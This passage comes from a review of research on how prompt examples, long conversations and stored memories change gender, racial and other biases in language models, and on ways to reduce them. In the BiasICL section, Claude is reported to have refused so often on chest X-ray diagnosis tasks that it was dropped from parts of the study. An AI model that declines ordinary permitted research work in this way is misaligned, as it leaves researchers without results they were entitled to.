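Other experiments make stereotypes look much less stable. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill a gap in a sentence with "he" or "she". In one sentence, a mechanic tells a customer that the repair is done, and the gap refers to the mechanic. The researchers then added a sentence before it about the same two people, using a pronoun that showed the customer's sex but gave no evidence about the mechanic's.

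All five models still tended to repeat the customer's gender. Without the extra sentence, four of the five made choices that correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. With it, only Llama 3.1 8B showed a significant correlation, which was weaker and appeared only after a male pronoun. Repetition did not explain everything either. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the earlier pronoun affected the choice in a way that an overall shift towards "he" or "she" could not explain.

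The two studies are probably compatible. The WinoBias examples contained both male and female pronouns, so any tendency to repeat the last pronoun would largely average out. Kumar and colleagues used only one pronoun, so nothing would offset that tendency. They also compared the models with human ratings, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues compared each model with itself. If this reading is right, a prompt in which every engineer is "he" could have effects that the WinoBias experiment would not detect.

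The time, place and audience described in a prompt can also affect how often a model chooses stereotypes. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 13 models which of three statements most people would consider typical, and varied the imagined setting. In the most detailed test, which covered six models, four chose stereotypes significantly more often when the setting was 1990 instead of 2030, by up to 9 percentage points. An imagined audience of people unlike "you" raised the rate by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Presenting the statement as gossip raised the rate in five of the six models, but lowered it in Llama and Mistral models in a larger test. Translating the questions into Hindi or Chinese had no significant effect. Because the question is about what other people find typical, the test measures knowledge of stereotypes as well as any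 tendency to act on them.

Language errors in the text can have a similar effect. According to *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), adding them to the WinoBias sentences raised the gender bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 29.2 to 34.4, and that of Qwen 2.5 32B from 6.7 to 12.2. Errors in the instruction made hardly any difference. The increase for Llama 3.1 8B is larger than the one from 100 stereotypical examples in the closely related Llama 3 8B, although the two studies may calculate bias differently.

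Results with very few examples are also erratic. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) found that moving from two examples to four raised Mistral 7B's share of female answers on one type of WinoBias sentence from 35% to 64%, while Phi-3.5 changed little. An increase of a few points between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of amplification unless the researchers have tried different wordings and sets of examples.

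### Long conversations

In a long conversation, a biased reply could act as an example for the next one. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes this as an established risk, where a slight gender bias in an early response can grow as the conversation continues. Newer evidence gives less support for a steady increase in bias.

Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, tested six models in conversations of up to ten turns, starting from 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. It was given the stereotype but told not to state it, and it wrote each new question in response to the previous answer. GPT-4o mini also labelled each reply as biased or not, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of three human annotators.

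The share of biased replies fluctuated from turn to turn without a consistent rise. Models often gave a biased reply and then an unbiased one, and long runs of biased replies were rare. Depending on the model, between 8% and 11% of conversations had their first biased reply in turns 6 to 10, so a five-turn test would have missed them. But such cases would appear even if earlier turns had no effect on the model's replies. If every reply had an independent 4% chance of being biased, 18% of conversations would contain a biased reply by turn 5, and 34% by turn 10.

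The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. Hida and colleagues also ran the models on *FairMT-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark whose user turns follow a fixed script. In one part, the user states stereotyped misinformation in the early turns, and the last turn tests whether the model repeats it. Five of the six models gave biased replies in 84% to 98% of these conversations, and Phi-4 did so in 38%. When the researchers asked about the stereotypes in a single question, the rates were between 2% and 13%. The scripted conversations are less natural and push the model towards the biased answer, so the gap shows how far a model will go along with a user's claims, not how often it would give biased replies in ordinary use.

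*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) reports that existing methods of altering a model's activations reduced bias in single replies, but that the bias returned through the dialogue history in longer conversations.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) provides evidence on longer histories, although it does not deal with stereotypes. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals, either with no history or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had the same answer. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 turns had as much effect as 50. The shift was about twice as large on questions where a model had been uncertain without any history, which fits the idea that earlier text has more influence when a question is ambiguous. Temkit interprets the change as a move towards the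 more common answer. However, the average score is negative, which by the paper's definition means a move away from that answer, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its size.

These shifts levelled off early, as the WinoBias scores did. This is consistent with the power laws for in-context learning, because the probability of an answer can keep rising after the model's choices have mostly settled.

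### Biased remarks in stored memory

Some assistants also have a long-term memory, which stores past exchanges outside the context window. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves stored items that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. A prejudiced remark can therefore reappear in the prompt weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated this with six models and three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). In each 100-turn simulation, a user asked academic and professional exam questions. Another model rewrote 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions, depending on the run, so that the user also made a biased remark, such as blaming a setback on a colleague's age. The exam question stayed the same, and the system stored both the question and the answer.

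Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation for an audit. They gave the model scenarios from a new benchmark of 3,776 decisions in nine domains, including race, gender, age, religion and disability. Each scenario described people who differed only in the group they belonged to, and the model scored each person from 0 to 100 on a measure such as efficiency, salary or trustworthiness. The model could retrieve memories during an audit, but the system did not store the audit itself.

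Ma and colleagues summarized each domain with a measure called generalized bias variance. For *K* groups with average scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and an overall mean *s̄*, it is

GBV = √[((*s*₁ − *s̄*)² + … + (*s*ₖ − *s̄*)²) / *K*].

Despite its name, the GBV is a standard deviation, and it is zero when every group gets the same average score. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average efficiency scores of 59.9 to 62-year-olds, 71.8 to 35-year-olds and 80.8 to 23-year-olds, for a GBV of 8.5. The model's GBV averaged over the nine domains works out to about 7, so it treated groups unequally before it had any memories to draw on.

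The table shows how much average GBV increased for two of the models after 80 turns, about 30% of which contained biased remarks.

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | +5.65 | +0.72 |
| LangMem | +2.31 | +2.43 |
| Letta | +1.72 | +0.23 |

With Mem0, roughly 24 biased remarks increased DeepSeek's disparity by more than three quarters. Ma and colleagues emphasize that closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed while most open models got worse. But with LangMem, Claude Haiku 3, also a closed model, got slightly worse than DeepSeek did, so the choice of memory system can matter as much as the choice of model. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was more resistant than the larger open models. They attribute this to its weaker in-context learning, which would also make it less responsive to helpful memories.

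In another experiment, they inserted remarks about only one domain and audited all nine. Bias increased in 70% of the pairs in which the remarks and the decisions concerned different domains. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often coincided with lower scores for racial minorities in hiring decisions. Random fluctuation would increase bias in about half of the pairs, so the spread between domains looks real but far from universal. Remarks about age often reduced other biases. The researchers suggest that these remarks, which stress speed and adaptability, led the models to score everyone on efficiency and give less weight to religion or nationality. They also tested whether labelling biased memories could limit the bias.

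Memory is hard to compare with a many-shot prompt. A many-shot prompt puts every example in the context window for every question, while a memory system may store 30 biased remarks and retrieve two for one decision and none for the next. The number of turns is therefore a poor guide to how much biased text the model receives. The stored remarks are also a user's claims about a group, whereas worked examples demonstrate how to answer the question.

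Retrieval adds another problem, because text that resembles a question may be irrelevant to it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that even truthful memories from ordinary use affected unrelated tasks. On its test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the average failure rate rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Memories can also lead to unequal treatment without containing any prejudice. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), models answered standard questions about other people's emotions after receiving a stored profile of the user. Their answers were better when the profile described someone from a privileged background, although the user's background was irrelevant to the questions.

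## Unequal error rates between groups as examples are added

Examples can make a model treat groups unequally even if none of them contains a stereotype, because models also learn how often each label appears. If most of the example applications from one district were refused, a model may refuse more new applicants from that district. In tests on skin images, uneven label proportions led models to predict cancer at rates that differed by up to about 30 percentage points between light and dark skin. Equal proportions are safer but do not guarantee equal treatment. With balanced examples, one model's existing gap narrowed, but another model developed a new one.

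### Label frequencies overall and within groups

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give an answer more often when that answer is more common among the examples. Researchers described it in GPT-3 in 2021. Group majority label bias is the same tendency within a group. The model gives positive answers more often for new cases from a group when a larger share of that group's examples are positive.

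Suppose a lender puts 100 past loan decisions in a prompt, 50 from each of two groups, and "positive" means approved.

| Prompt | Group A approved | Group B approved | Overall base rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0 points |
| Unbalanced | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 60 points |

A developer who counts only total approvals will find 50 in both prompts and conclude that neither is skewed. To see the difference, the developer has to count the labels separately for each group, which requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

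Learning a group's base rate can make a model more accurate if the new cases have the same base rates as the examples. If the groups in the new cases are in fact alike, it causes errors. Let π be the share of truly positive cases, the same in both groups. Then

gap in positive predictions = π × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − π) × (gap in false positive rates).

The true positive rate is the share of positive cases the model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases it wrongly calls positive. If two groups have the same share of positive cases, the gap in how often the model predicts positive is a weighted average of the gaps in these two rates, so at least one of those gaps must be at least as large. For example, if a model predicts cancer 30 percentage points more often for one of two groups with the same cancer rate, the groups' rates of missed cancers or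 of false alarms differ by 30 points or more.

### Majority label bias in short and long prompts

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, where they asked models to judge whether single steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. In one task, the prompt held 689 examples, 77% of them marked correct. Qwen3.5-27B accepted about 98% of the correct test steps but caught only 42 of the 104 incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was still 85%, because most of the test steps were correct too.

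The examples contained enough information to catch more of the errors, since a separate prediction model using Qwen's internal representations of them caught 93 of the 104. But Mo and colleagues were promoting that combination, and they did not repeat the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, so some of Qwen's leniency may have a cause other than the imbalance.

The effect can also depend on which label is more common. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B grade another model's answers to questions about videos, with four graded examples in the prompt. On one dataset, human graders accepted 56.5% of the answers, and Llama accepted about 55% when the prompt had two accepted and two rejected examples. It accepted 86% when three of the four examples were accepted, but 58% when three were rejected, which is close to its rate with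 balanced prompts. A second dataset gave a similar result.

They attribute the asymmetry to the model's existing tendency to answer "yes", which examples of rejection had to overcome before they could lower the acceptance rate. The evidence for the asymmetry is weak, because they tried only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of questions. If the asymmetry is real, mostly positive examples for one group could raise its approvals by more than mostly negative examples for the other group would lower theirs.

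Stronger models may be less susceptible. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that larger and instruction-tuned Salamandra models depended less on the majority label in a sentiment test with four examples.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

In *BiasICL*, a team at Stanford tested both kinds of label bias on medical images, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to identify whether a skin lesion was malignant. The team had 415 images with biopsy results, half of light skin and half of dark skin, and left out intermediate skin tones to make the contrast clearer. They drew examples from 311 images and tested the models on the other 104. In each group, about a quarter of the test images were malignant. The other task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on a chest X-ray. The team used 400 patients for the examples and 100 for the test, with equal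 numbers of men and women, and of patients with and without the condition.

When the researchers raised the share of positive examples for both groups, the models' positive predictions rose almost in proportion. They then kept the number of examples fixed and widened the difference between the groups' base rates. On the skin images, the gap in predictions reached about 30 points for each model. Since malignancy was equally common in both groups of test images, the gap could only come from unequal error rates. On the X-rays, the largest gap was closer to 10 points.

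The team explains the difference by saying that a model has to recognize a group before it can associate a label with it. The models identified skin tone from the photographs very accurately without any examples, but they were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray, even with up to 50 examples. The team therefore expects group majority label bias to grow as models get better at recognizing such attributes.

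However, a model that can recognize a patient's sex may not use it in its predictions. In the published reviews of *BiasICL*, one reviewer noted that GPT-4o seemed better than the other models at identifying sex from X-rays, yet its pneumothorax predictions varied less. The *BiasICL* team suggested that safety training might discourage a model from using sex in a diagnosis, but they did not test this.

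Refusals also limited the comparison. All three models refused to guess patients' race from X-rays. Claude declined to answer so often that the team excluded it from the X-ray test of overall base rates and from the entire later test with balanced examples, which therefore covers only GPT-4o and Gemini. A reviewer noted that Claude was explicitly instructed to ensure demographic fairness, which may have encouraged it to abstain.

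### Adding balanced examples

In the balanced test, both groups had the same base rate in the prompt, and it matched the rate in the test images. The team then increased the number of examples, up to about 160 for skin lesions and 80 for X-rays. If unequal base rates were the only problem, adding these balanced examples should not have created a gap.

Without examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. As the team added balanced examples, the measured disparity *D*(*k*) grew, and the model came to predict malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini started with a gap of about 20 points in the same direction, and the examples reduced it somewhat. On the X-rays, neither model showed much difference between men and women, however many examples it received.

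The team also compared how well GPT-4o identified malignant lesions in each group, using the F1 score. This score combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × cancers found / (2 × cancers found + false alarms + missed cancers).

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that finds no cancers. With more examples, GPT-4o's score rose for patients with dark skin and fell for patients with light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of each. Adding images of light skin made the model worse at diagnosing cancer in patients with light skin, although a developer would expect more data about a group to improve diagnosis for that group.

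The team did not find out why. The rise in F1 may come from the rise in malignancy predictions for dark skin, since a model that calls more lesions malignant will also find more of the cancers. The F1 score alone can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't separate the cancers found from the false alarms.

The F1 scores are based on only about 12 malignant test images in each group. If a model found six of 12 cancers and raised eight false alarms, its F1 score would be 0.46, and finding one more cancer would raise it to 0.52. The 10-point gap in GPT-4o's predictions also corresponds to only about five of the 52 test images in a group. The team repeated each experiment three times with different examples, but this added no new test patients.

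In reply to the reviewers, the team argued that average predictions depend less on the particular test images than F1 scores do. They reported that most of the shifts they tested were statistically significant, though at least one of the X-ray results was not. They had also seen the same trends with different wordings, but had not varied the wording systematically. The evidence that models pick up unequal base rates is therefore stronger than the evidence that balanced examples help one group at the other's expense.

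### Larger prompts copy a gap more closely

In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of examples affects the way models copy unequal base rates. The models wrote artificial, census-like records, which a developer might use to train another system. In the example records, half of the men had a high income, and the researchers varied the share of women who did. They told the models to produce equal numbers of men and women, so that only the incomes would differ.

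In the records Mixtral 8x7B generated, the share of women with high incomes rose with the share in the examples, while the share of men with high incomes stayed near 50%. The gap between the sexes tracked the examples more closely with 80 examples than with 20. Models from other families copied the pattern to different degrees, and a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model did so most strongly.

Recasens and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of what the model would generate by itself and what the examples show, with the examples weighted more heavily as their number grows. In a simple version, if the model has no gap of its own and the examples have a gap of 60 points, the output will have a gap of 30 points when the examples have a weight of 0.5 and 54 points when they have a weight of 0.9. This account fits the results for unequal base rates and for Gemini, whose gap narrowed with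 balanced examples. It cannot explain why GPT-4o developed a gap that was absent from both its zero-shot predictions and the labels in the prompt.

The study also shows a limit of checking for bias by sex and race separately. Recasens and colleagues wrote examples in which Black women and White men were more likely to have high incomes, and White women and Black men less likely. Suppose the rates were 80% and 20% and the four groups were the same size. Women, men, Black people and White people would then each average 50%, so a developer who compared the sexes and then the races would find no difference. The model Granite 8B reproduced the pattern, and the differences between the four groups widened with more examples.

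### Different choices of examples

Two prompts with the same number of examples can also produce different gaps. *The Silent Amplifier* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared four ways of choosing examples for a test in which models labeled sentences as angry, fearful, joyful or sad. Each sentence contained a name or pronoun associated with a gender and a race. The prompts held 18 examples, and the models were mainly OPT, GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Llama 2, which date from 2021 to 2023. These few-shot results on old models are weak evidence of how current models would respond to hundreds of examples.

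The researchers used three measures of bias:

- AvgGF is the difference between two groups in overall accuracy.
- MaxTG is the largest difference in recall for any one emotion. Recall is the share of the sentences with that emotion that the model labels correctly.
- MaxFG is the largest difference in any one kind of mistake, such as labelling sad sentences as fearful.

For OPT-6.7B they published a full breakdown of one case, with these values for recall:

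| Emotion | Women, no examples | Men, no examples | Gap | Women, with examples | Men, with examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

MaxTG, the largest gap in each half of the table, rose from 0.32 to 0.46. Guo and colleagues emphasize sadness, where the gap nearly tripled and reversed direction. With examples, the model labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fearful, compared with 8% of those about women. But the gaps for the other three emotions shrank, and the average of the four gaps fell from 0.21 to 0.14.

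The overall difference in accuracy (AvgGF), by contrast, grew from roughly 3 points to 14. Assuming each emotion had the same number of sentences, accuracy for women rose from about 71% to 87%, while accuracy for men stayed at about 73%. Without examples, the model was more accurate for men on two emotions and for women on the other two, so the differences partly cancelled out. Whether the examples made this model more biased depends on whether a developer cares most about the gap in overall accuracy, on the worst emotion or on the typical emotion.

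This case is also one of the worst in the study. Guo and colleagues repeated each test with different random seeds, which changed the examples in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, OPT-6.7B's MaxTG averaged 0.18 and reached 0.47 in the worst run. Much of the paper's claim that examples amplify bias concerns the worst runs, whose gaps exceeded the worst zero-shot gaps for some models. On average, random examples appear to have mostly reduced both MaxTG and MaxFG, because the scales for both measures extend downwards from zero in the paper's chart of average changes.

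Both results can be true, because choosing examples at random adds a source of variation that a zero-shot prompt lacks. The average gap can fall even though an unlucky set of examples produces a larger gap than any zero-shot run. The worst case matters to a developer who uses one prompt for months, because all of the results depend on the same set of examples.

Small samples probably inflate these measures as well. The rates in the breakdown suggest that each comes from only about 25 sentences. If a model had a true recall of 80% for both genders and all four emotions, chance alone would give it an average MaxTG of about 0.17, close to the 0.18 for OPT-6.7B. MaxTG is the largest of several noisy gaps, so its average is above zero even for an unbiased model.

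Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness when comparing methods for selecting examples. On GPT-J 6B, random selection gave an average accuracy of 84%, with an average accuracy gap between genders of 4 percentage points. Selecting text that is more predictable to the model gave an average accuracy of 83%, but the average gap was 9 points. Guo and colleagues also propose ReBE, a trained addition to the prompt, to reduce such gaps.

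Results from medical images are similarly mixed. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B eight examples for diagnosing glaucoma from eye scans. The table shows the model's accuracy and how much it differed between the best- and worst-served groups.

| Choice of examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
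|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9% | 5.1 points | 11.3 points | 13.2 points |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 points | 5.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Most similar to the new case | 65.3% | 3.2 points | 4.2 points | 15.0 points |
| Spread across clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 12.7 points |

Eight of the nine gaps are smaller with examples than without. The exception is the ethnicity gap under the most accurate of these methods. The exact figures may be unreliable, though, because another table in the paper lists the "most similar" row's accuracy, gender gap and race gap under a different method.

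Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to unbalanced examples. Across attributes and selection methods, the size of the gap correlated with how unevenly the examples represented the groups (0.67). But ethnicity, which had the least balanced examples, also had the largest gap when the prompt contained no examples. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect how difficult each group's scans are for the model.

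### Text length and other incidental features

Examples can also produce unequal errors through a feature with no obvious connection to any group, such as text length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, models learned to use length as a clue to a text's label, and accuracy fell for test texts whose length did not match that of the examples with the same label.

On one dataset, a difference of about three words between the labels' average lengths was enough to produce a bias, and larger differences produced larger biases. Bigger models were not consistently more or less susceptible, although the largest model compared had only 6.7 billion parameters.

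These experiments did not compare groups of people, but message length could easily stand in for group membership. Suppose customers writing in a second language send shorter messages, and short messages in a bank's records more often carry the label "suspected fraud". A model given these records as examples could then flag those customers more often without any mention of their language or nationality. Deleting names and demographic details from the examples would not prevent this, and the bank could detect the imbalance by counting labels by group only if it knew which customers wrote in a second language.

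More examples don't always make a model rely more on such clues. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examined models that read clinical notes and wrongly inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. For Llama 70B, the error rate on notes involving alcohol fell from 66% without examples to 46% with up to eight. The results probably differ because the length experiments used examples chosen to make the misleading clue work, while ordinary clinical examples would include patients who drink but don't take drugs.

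The length study supports the same conclusion. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to have a length bias, 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt were enough to counteract it. Examples with the opposite length pattern taught the model the opposite bias. Random choice worked because length and label were not strongly linked in the data as a whole. If short messages in a bank's records are more often labelled as fraud, a random sample of those records will usually show the same pattern.

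## Reducing bias in prompts with many examples

If random sampling reproduces the slant in a bank's records, the bank has to correct it. It can choose the examples differently, add instructions, train a short prefix for the prompt, label biased memories, or have the model reason before it answers. Each method has lowered a bias score in at least one experiment, but several raised it in other models. Almost all the evidence from prompts with as many as 100 examples concerns the choice of examples.

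### Choosing and ordering the examples

To correct unequal base rates, the developer can resample the records so that each label is as common in the prompt as in the cases the model will face, first overall and then within each group.

This requires group labels and an estimate of the true base rates, which the bank can't take from its past decisions if those decisions were unfair. The developer can also run out of rarer cases when filling a long prompt. If the records contain only ten approvals from one group, a 50% base rate limits that group to 20 examples, unless the developer repeats some or writes new ones. Matching the base rates may not be enough, since GPT-4o developed a gap on skin images in the BiasICL experiments even when they matched.

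To reduce stereotyping, a developer can overcorrect the examples. Sivakumar and colleagues drew counter-stereotypical examples in proportion to Llama 3 8B's bias for each occupation. If the model's bias were 60 points for carpenters and 20 for cooks, carpenters would appear three times as often as cooks. This prompt gave the lowest bias score in their occupation test, 15.1%, and part of that remaining bias ran opposite to the stereotype.

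Counter-stereotypical examples also made the model less accurate. With 100 such examples, about occupations outside the benchmark, accuracy on the clear sentences fell by 7 percentage points, to 88.0%, and the bias score was 16.8%. A neutral mixture that included "Unknown" answers gave the same bias score but lowered accuracy further, to 80.9%.

The order of the examples matters too. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested GPT-3 on the same benchmark with 16 examples. Shuffling them reduced the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences the most. Putting all the examples of either kind at the end widened the gap, so a developer who adds a block of counter-stereotypes to the end of an existing prompt could increase bias. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with hundreds of examples.

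### Debiasing instructions

An instruction is easier to add than a new set of examples, and it needs no group labels. Sivakumar and colleagues compared several kinds, mostly in prompts without examples:

- A plain instruction asks for an unbiased answer. They reported the best of the 11 wordings they tried.
- In self-debiasing, the model either explains which assumptions would be stereotyped before it answers, or answers and then reconsiders.
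- Causality-based prompting first replaces the people in the question with neutral placeholders, then asks again with the original words, so that the model settles the facts before it sees the occupations.
- Explicit anti-stereotypes tell the model that all, or most, of the people in a job belong to the sex that does not usually hold it.

The table gives the bias scores, where zero is ideal.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
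|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 9.9% | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Plain instruction | 25.8% | 11.8% | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Self-debiasing, explanation | 29.0% | 9.0% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-debiasing, second answer | 29.6% | 10.6% | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| Causality-based | 5.7% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Anti-stereotypes, "all" | 18.1% | 29.0% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Anti-stereotypes, "most" | 9.3% | 18.1% | 12.3% | 19.9% |

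Mistral's starting score looks like a copying error. The model scored about 29% with three examples, so the true starting score is probably similar.

Plain instructions and self-debiasing made little difference to any model. Causality-based prompting reduced bias in all four, most of all Llama 3 8B, but Falcon's accuracy on the clear sentences fell from 92.8% to 77.1%, and a model can look fairer because it answers badly for everyone.

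Anti-stereotype statements reduced bias in the three more biased models but increased it in Llama 3 70B, which already had little bias. The "all" version nearly tripled that model's bias score and reversed the direction, so it now tended to associate women with jobs it had previously associated with men. Llama 3 8B also overcorrected. Its accuracy on stereotypical sentences fell from 98.4% to 80.5%, below its accuracy on counter-stereotypical ones. The "most" version avoided much of this damage and slightly raised the model's overall accuracy. A developer also has to know the stereotype for every case before writing these statements.

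Results for gender may not hold for other attributes. When Sivakumar and colleagues tried the methods on questions about age, religion and other attributes, causality-based prompting cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about physical appearance from 76.5% to 59.4%. A method that assigned the model a role and asked it to reflect on its answer cut accuracy on questions about sexual orientation from 92.1% to 53.6%. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) warns of a possible "false prosperity" in prompt-based debiasing and calls for better measures of bias.

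### A trained prefix

Guo and colleagues developed ReBE, which replaces the written instruction with a few trained "virtual tokens" at the start of the prompt. Each virtual token is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed. For example, using 20 virtual tokens of 4,096 numbers each would mean training about 82,000 numbers, while the model itself has billions.

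The training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing some pairs of sentences as similar and others as different. Take a sad sentence about a man. Its positive partners, the set *P*, are sad sentences about women, and its negative partners, the set *A*, are angry, fearful or joyful sentences about men. If *z* is the model's internal representation of a sentence, scaled to a standard length, the loss for sentence *i* is the average over all *j* in *P* of

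−log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₖ / τ)],

where the sum runs over all *k* in *A*. The product *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ is larger for more similar sentences, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

With one positive and one negative partner, the loss is the negative partner's similarity minus the positive partner's, all divided by τ. If τ is 0.5 and the sad sentence about a man has a similarity of 0.8 to a sad sentence about a woman (the positive partner) and 0.2 to a joyful sentence about a man (the negative partner), the loss is −1.2. Swapping the similarities makes it +1.2. Because training minimizes the loss, it pushes the model to group sentences by emotion instead of gender.

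Guo and colleagues combine this with an ordinary accuracy loss:

total loss = α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × bias loss.

Training needs the accuracy loss as well as the bias loss. Training GPT-J 6B on the bias loss alone reduced average MaxTG, the largest gap in recall between men and women, from 0.15 to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 26%, about what random guessing among four emotions would give. With both losses, accuracy stayed at 84% and MaxTG in the worst run fell from 0.30 to 0.22, while MaxFG, the largest gap in one kind of mistake, rose slightly.

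Their comparison on OPT-6.7B shows how much ReBE adds to a good choice of examples.

| Method | Accuracy | Average MaxTG | Worst MaxTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 81% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Gender-balanced examples | 80% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual examples | 77% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Relevant and varied examples | 87% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Random examples with ReBE | 78% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Relevant and varied examples with ReBE | 87% | 0.12 | 0.25 |

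Choosing relevant and varied examples reduced bias slightly more than adding ReBE to random ones, and it required no gender labels. Balancing the examples by gender mainly improved the worst run. The averages vary by 0.05 to 0.09 between runs, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

ReBE lowered the worst MaxTG and the worst MaxFG in all eight combinations of model and selection method. However, Guo and colleagues had picked the models with the largest accuracy gaps for these tests, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again.

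ReBE needs group labels for its training sentences, 400 in this case, but not for new questions. It also needs access to the model's input layer, which companies that sell closed models rarely give. Longer prompts may weaken ReBE. As Guo and colleagues added examples, bias fell and then rose again while accuracy kept improving, and they settled on 18 examples.

### One example of neutral reasoning

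In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a single worked example whose reasoning ignores gender unless it is relevant. Their stated aim is to find the reasoning *r* that maximizes

*I*(*r*; *a* | *q*) − λ*I*(*r*; *g* | *s*).

*I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards reasoning that points to the correct answer *a* to the question *q*. The second penalizes reasoning that reflects gender stereotypes *g* beyond what the relevant content *s* justifies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method approximates this aim in three stages, without calculating either term.

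First, the researchers look for questions on which the target model gives the stereotypical wrong answer and a stronger reference model, GPT-4, gives the right one. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning, checks it against the correct answer, removes unsupported assumptions about gender, and revises the text three times. Finally, the researchers test the examples on development questions, discard any that lower accuracy, and put the one with the lowest bias score in front of every new question.

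The method reduced bias in six models by 33% to 61%, averaged over four datasets that test whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to. These percentages give a small gap on one dataset as much weight as a large gap on another. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap fell from 44.8 to 25.4 points for Llama 3 8B and from 40.4 to 28.6 for GPT-4o, but it stayed above 20 points in five of the six models. Qiu and colleagues report little loss of general ability, although GPT-3.5's score on a common-sense test fell from 64.6% to 58.8%.

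They also tested a fixed preamble about people in unexpected jobs, such as a woman who became a mechanical engineer. It widened Llama 3 8B's WinoBias gap to 59.2 points, whereas the anti-stereotypes in Sivakumar and colleagues' tests had reduced the same model's bias. One possible reason is that the anti-stereotypes named the occupations in the question, while the preamble only drew attention to gender.

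DR.GAP requires questions with known stereotypical answers, but it doesn't require group labels for the cases a developer wants to classify. The tests covered only gender, and the method's usual prompt has one example. A version that combined examples from several datasets did better on some tests and worse on others. On one dataset, it made Llama 2 more biased than it was without any debiasing. It is therefore unclear whether one neutral example would still help when placed before 200 biased ones, or whether many neutral examples would help more.

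### Labels on biased memories

For assistants with long-term memory, Ma and colleagues propose Dynamic Memory Tagging. A separate model, which has no memory of its own, audits each stored exchange. If it rates the likelihood of bias above a threshold, it attaches a label giving the type of bias and whom it favours, such as young people. The assistant then receives the label with the memory and can treat the remark as a user's opinion. The paper is inconsistent about whether the audit happens before storage or after retrieval, which would affect how often it has to run.

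With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the auditor, tagging reduced the growth in disparity by 43% to 55% across six combinations of two assistants and three memory systems, and by more than half in four of them. The largest increase, for DeepSeek with the Mem0 memory system, fell from 5.65 points to 2.55. But the model's disparity was already about 7 points before it had any memories, and tagging did not reduce that, so the total fell by only about a quarter.

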